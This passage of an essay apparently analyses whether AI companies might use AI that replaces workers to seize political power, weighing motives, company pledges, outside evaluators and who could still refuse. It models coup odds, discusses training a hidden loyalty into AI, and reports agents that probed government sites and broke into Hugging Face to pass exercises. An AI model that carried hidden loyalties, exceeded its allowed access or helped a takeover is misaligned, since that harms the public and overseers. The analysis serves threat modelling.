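| The public demands heavy taxes and a break-up | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
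| The company settles with the public at a cost of 5 | 50 | 55 | no chance is enough |

Displacement greatly strengthens profit as a reason to build AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has claimed a potential market of $30 trillion, about as much as the American economy produces in a year. A market that size would probably include much of what employers now pay their staff. But a developer can earn this money lawfully. The developer already has the AI income that a politician might seize power to get, and people who own billions gain little from a few billion more. Displacement therefore leaves profit roughly unchanged as a motive for takeover, unless a government begins to take most of the money.

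Developers feared their rivals before AI replaced anyone, but replacing people with AI strengthens this fear. A competitor who still needed thousands of human supporters would be unlikely to succeed in a coup. If a developer's leaders put the risk of a successful coup at 10%, carrying on would be worth 54 to them, still more than taking control. Once the competitor could replace those supporters with machines, the risk might rise to 50%, and leaders who had never wanted to rule might decide to seize control first.

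The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model that researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute made of a race between two sides. In the model, the more the winner stands to gain, the fewer the conditions under which both sides can rationally agree to stop. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies that the winner would gain everything. Even so, a developer that fears a rival usually has reason to build faster or to ask the state to restrain the rival, and both are much less risky than a coup.

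Developers who believe their own purposes are good have more reason to want control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its institutions were ready. Somebody who believes this might ask for stronger institutions, as Amodei has done, or might decide that nobody else can be trusted with AI. Replacing staff with AI doesn't create that conviction or change it much, but an executive surrounded by obedient AI systems instead of colleagues would hear fewer objections.

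Of the four, only public anger over lost jobs starts with AI replacing workers. If voters demand that the government tax or break up AI companies, the owners could gain a defensive motive like the mill owner's. A cheap enough settlement would remove that motive. Developers can also hire lobbyists, so a coup would look attractive only if regulation threatened nearly everything they had.

### What developers have promised and done

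In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says its mission is to make sure that this benefits everyone. The company therefore openly aims to build machines that could do most people's jobs. If it succeeds, those machines could also do many of the jobs a coup requires. OpenAI also promises in the charter that its primary duty is to humanity (Euronews, 2026).

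In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promises to resist the concentration of power in a few hands (Altman, 2026), and OpenAI (2026) repeats the pledge in its policy agenda. The Decoder observes that Altman offers everyone access to AI but doesn't mention a market with many competing providers, so OpenAI could keep its central position. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits, noticed that OpenAI had dropped safety from its mission statement, which he takes as a sign that it puts profit first (Fortune, 2026). Promises like Altman's are weak evidence either way, because a company that planned to concentrate power would also have reason to make them.

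Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites. The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among developers in democracies, and eventually an agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it by giving them the same access as employees, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

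On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. In November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He also proposed a law that would let the government block the training or internal use of a dangerous model, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary.

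A company racing to seize power would lose time by pausing training and would be unlikely to want outsiders examining its internal systems, so these steps are some evidence against a plan for takeover. But OpenAI paused after embarrassing failures, which any company might do to avoid liability, and both companies can resume training or withdraw access when they choose.

### Self-interest and sincerity

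Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies this argument to pacing. It predicts that new rules would burden small companies and makers of open models more than Anthropic, which could afford to comply. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent, and alleges that METR gets part of its funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

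In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere, but denies that his moral concerns and financial interests can ever coincide. Karpf says Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf adds that bank inspectors have influence because governments can punish banks, whereas an evaluator invited by a company can only report its findings.

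Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also points out that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies that could profit from them.

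Alexander makes a strong case that the leaders believe their warnings. Most of Karpf's argument still holds, because someone can sincerely fear AI and also propose the rules that suit his own company best. A sincere executive could also have a motive for takeover, since someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity has more reason to fear a careless rival.

The proposals could raise or lower the risk of a coup. Evaluators with an employee's access might notice an executive secretly using a system, particularly if they reported to a government that could punish the company. But rules that drove out smaller developers would leave fewer people in control of the strongest systems. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, already sees two American companies as dominant. A slower pace would be safer if the law also required those companies to share access to their systems.

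### Whom a developer would still need

An AI company depends on many people outside its staff. Chip makers, whom AI is unlikely to replace soon, could refuse to supply a developer that seized power. Their refusal would come too late to stop a coup, but it would make it harder for the new regime to last.

Power station crews could act much faster. The strikers in Berlin made the city ungovernable within days. A data centre that loses electricity stops at once unless it has its own generators and fuel. Until robots can do the crews' repair work, the crews will keep much of the leverage that the strikers used to defeat Kapp.

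Investors have influence over a developer mainly while it needs their money. AI can't replace investors, but the revenue from replacing workers can make their funding unnecessary. Karpf reports that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row, and Hot Air puts its value at about $1.5 trillion after it sold shares to the public. Shareholders could sell their shares or sue if they suspected a plot, but that would deter its leaders only while courts and stock markets still worked.

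The state is the greatest obstacle to a developer seizing power, because it can send police to arrest the company's directors and soldiers to occupy its data centres. A developer has no army, so it would probably have to get its systems into the state's army, and officials would have to choose to install them. A government that came to need its citizens less, and so replaced its soldiers and clerks with one company's machines, would give that company the staff for a coup. If the government kept people in those posts, or could check the machines thoroughly, the developer would still face people able to refuse.

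Researchers inside the company can refuse too. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, and Alberto credits him with helping to make such fears mainstream. If AI systems did all of a company's research, it would have no human researchers who could refuse or resign.

### Keeping control of its own AI

A developer who used AI to seize power would also have to trust the AI to hand that power over. Suppose its leaders feared a rival, as in the table, and so needed at least a 60% chance of success to justify an attempt. If their systems had a 70% chance of winning and an 80% chance of obeying afterwards, the leaders would have only a 56% chance of ending up in control, and would do better not to try.

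Secrecy makes it harder to train a hidden loyalty correctly. Most of the company's safety researchers could not examine the loyalty without learning of the plot, so fewer people would look for mistakes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only meant to solve practice exercises, and OpenAI did not foresee what they would do to pass. An executive planning a coup would give AI systems far more power than those agents had, after removing the people who might have been able to stop the systems.
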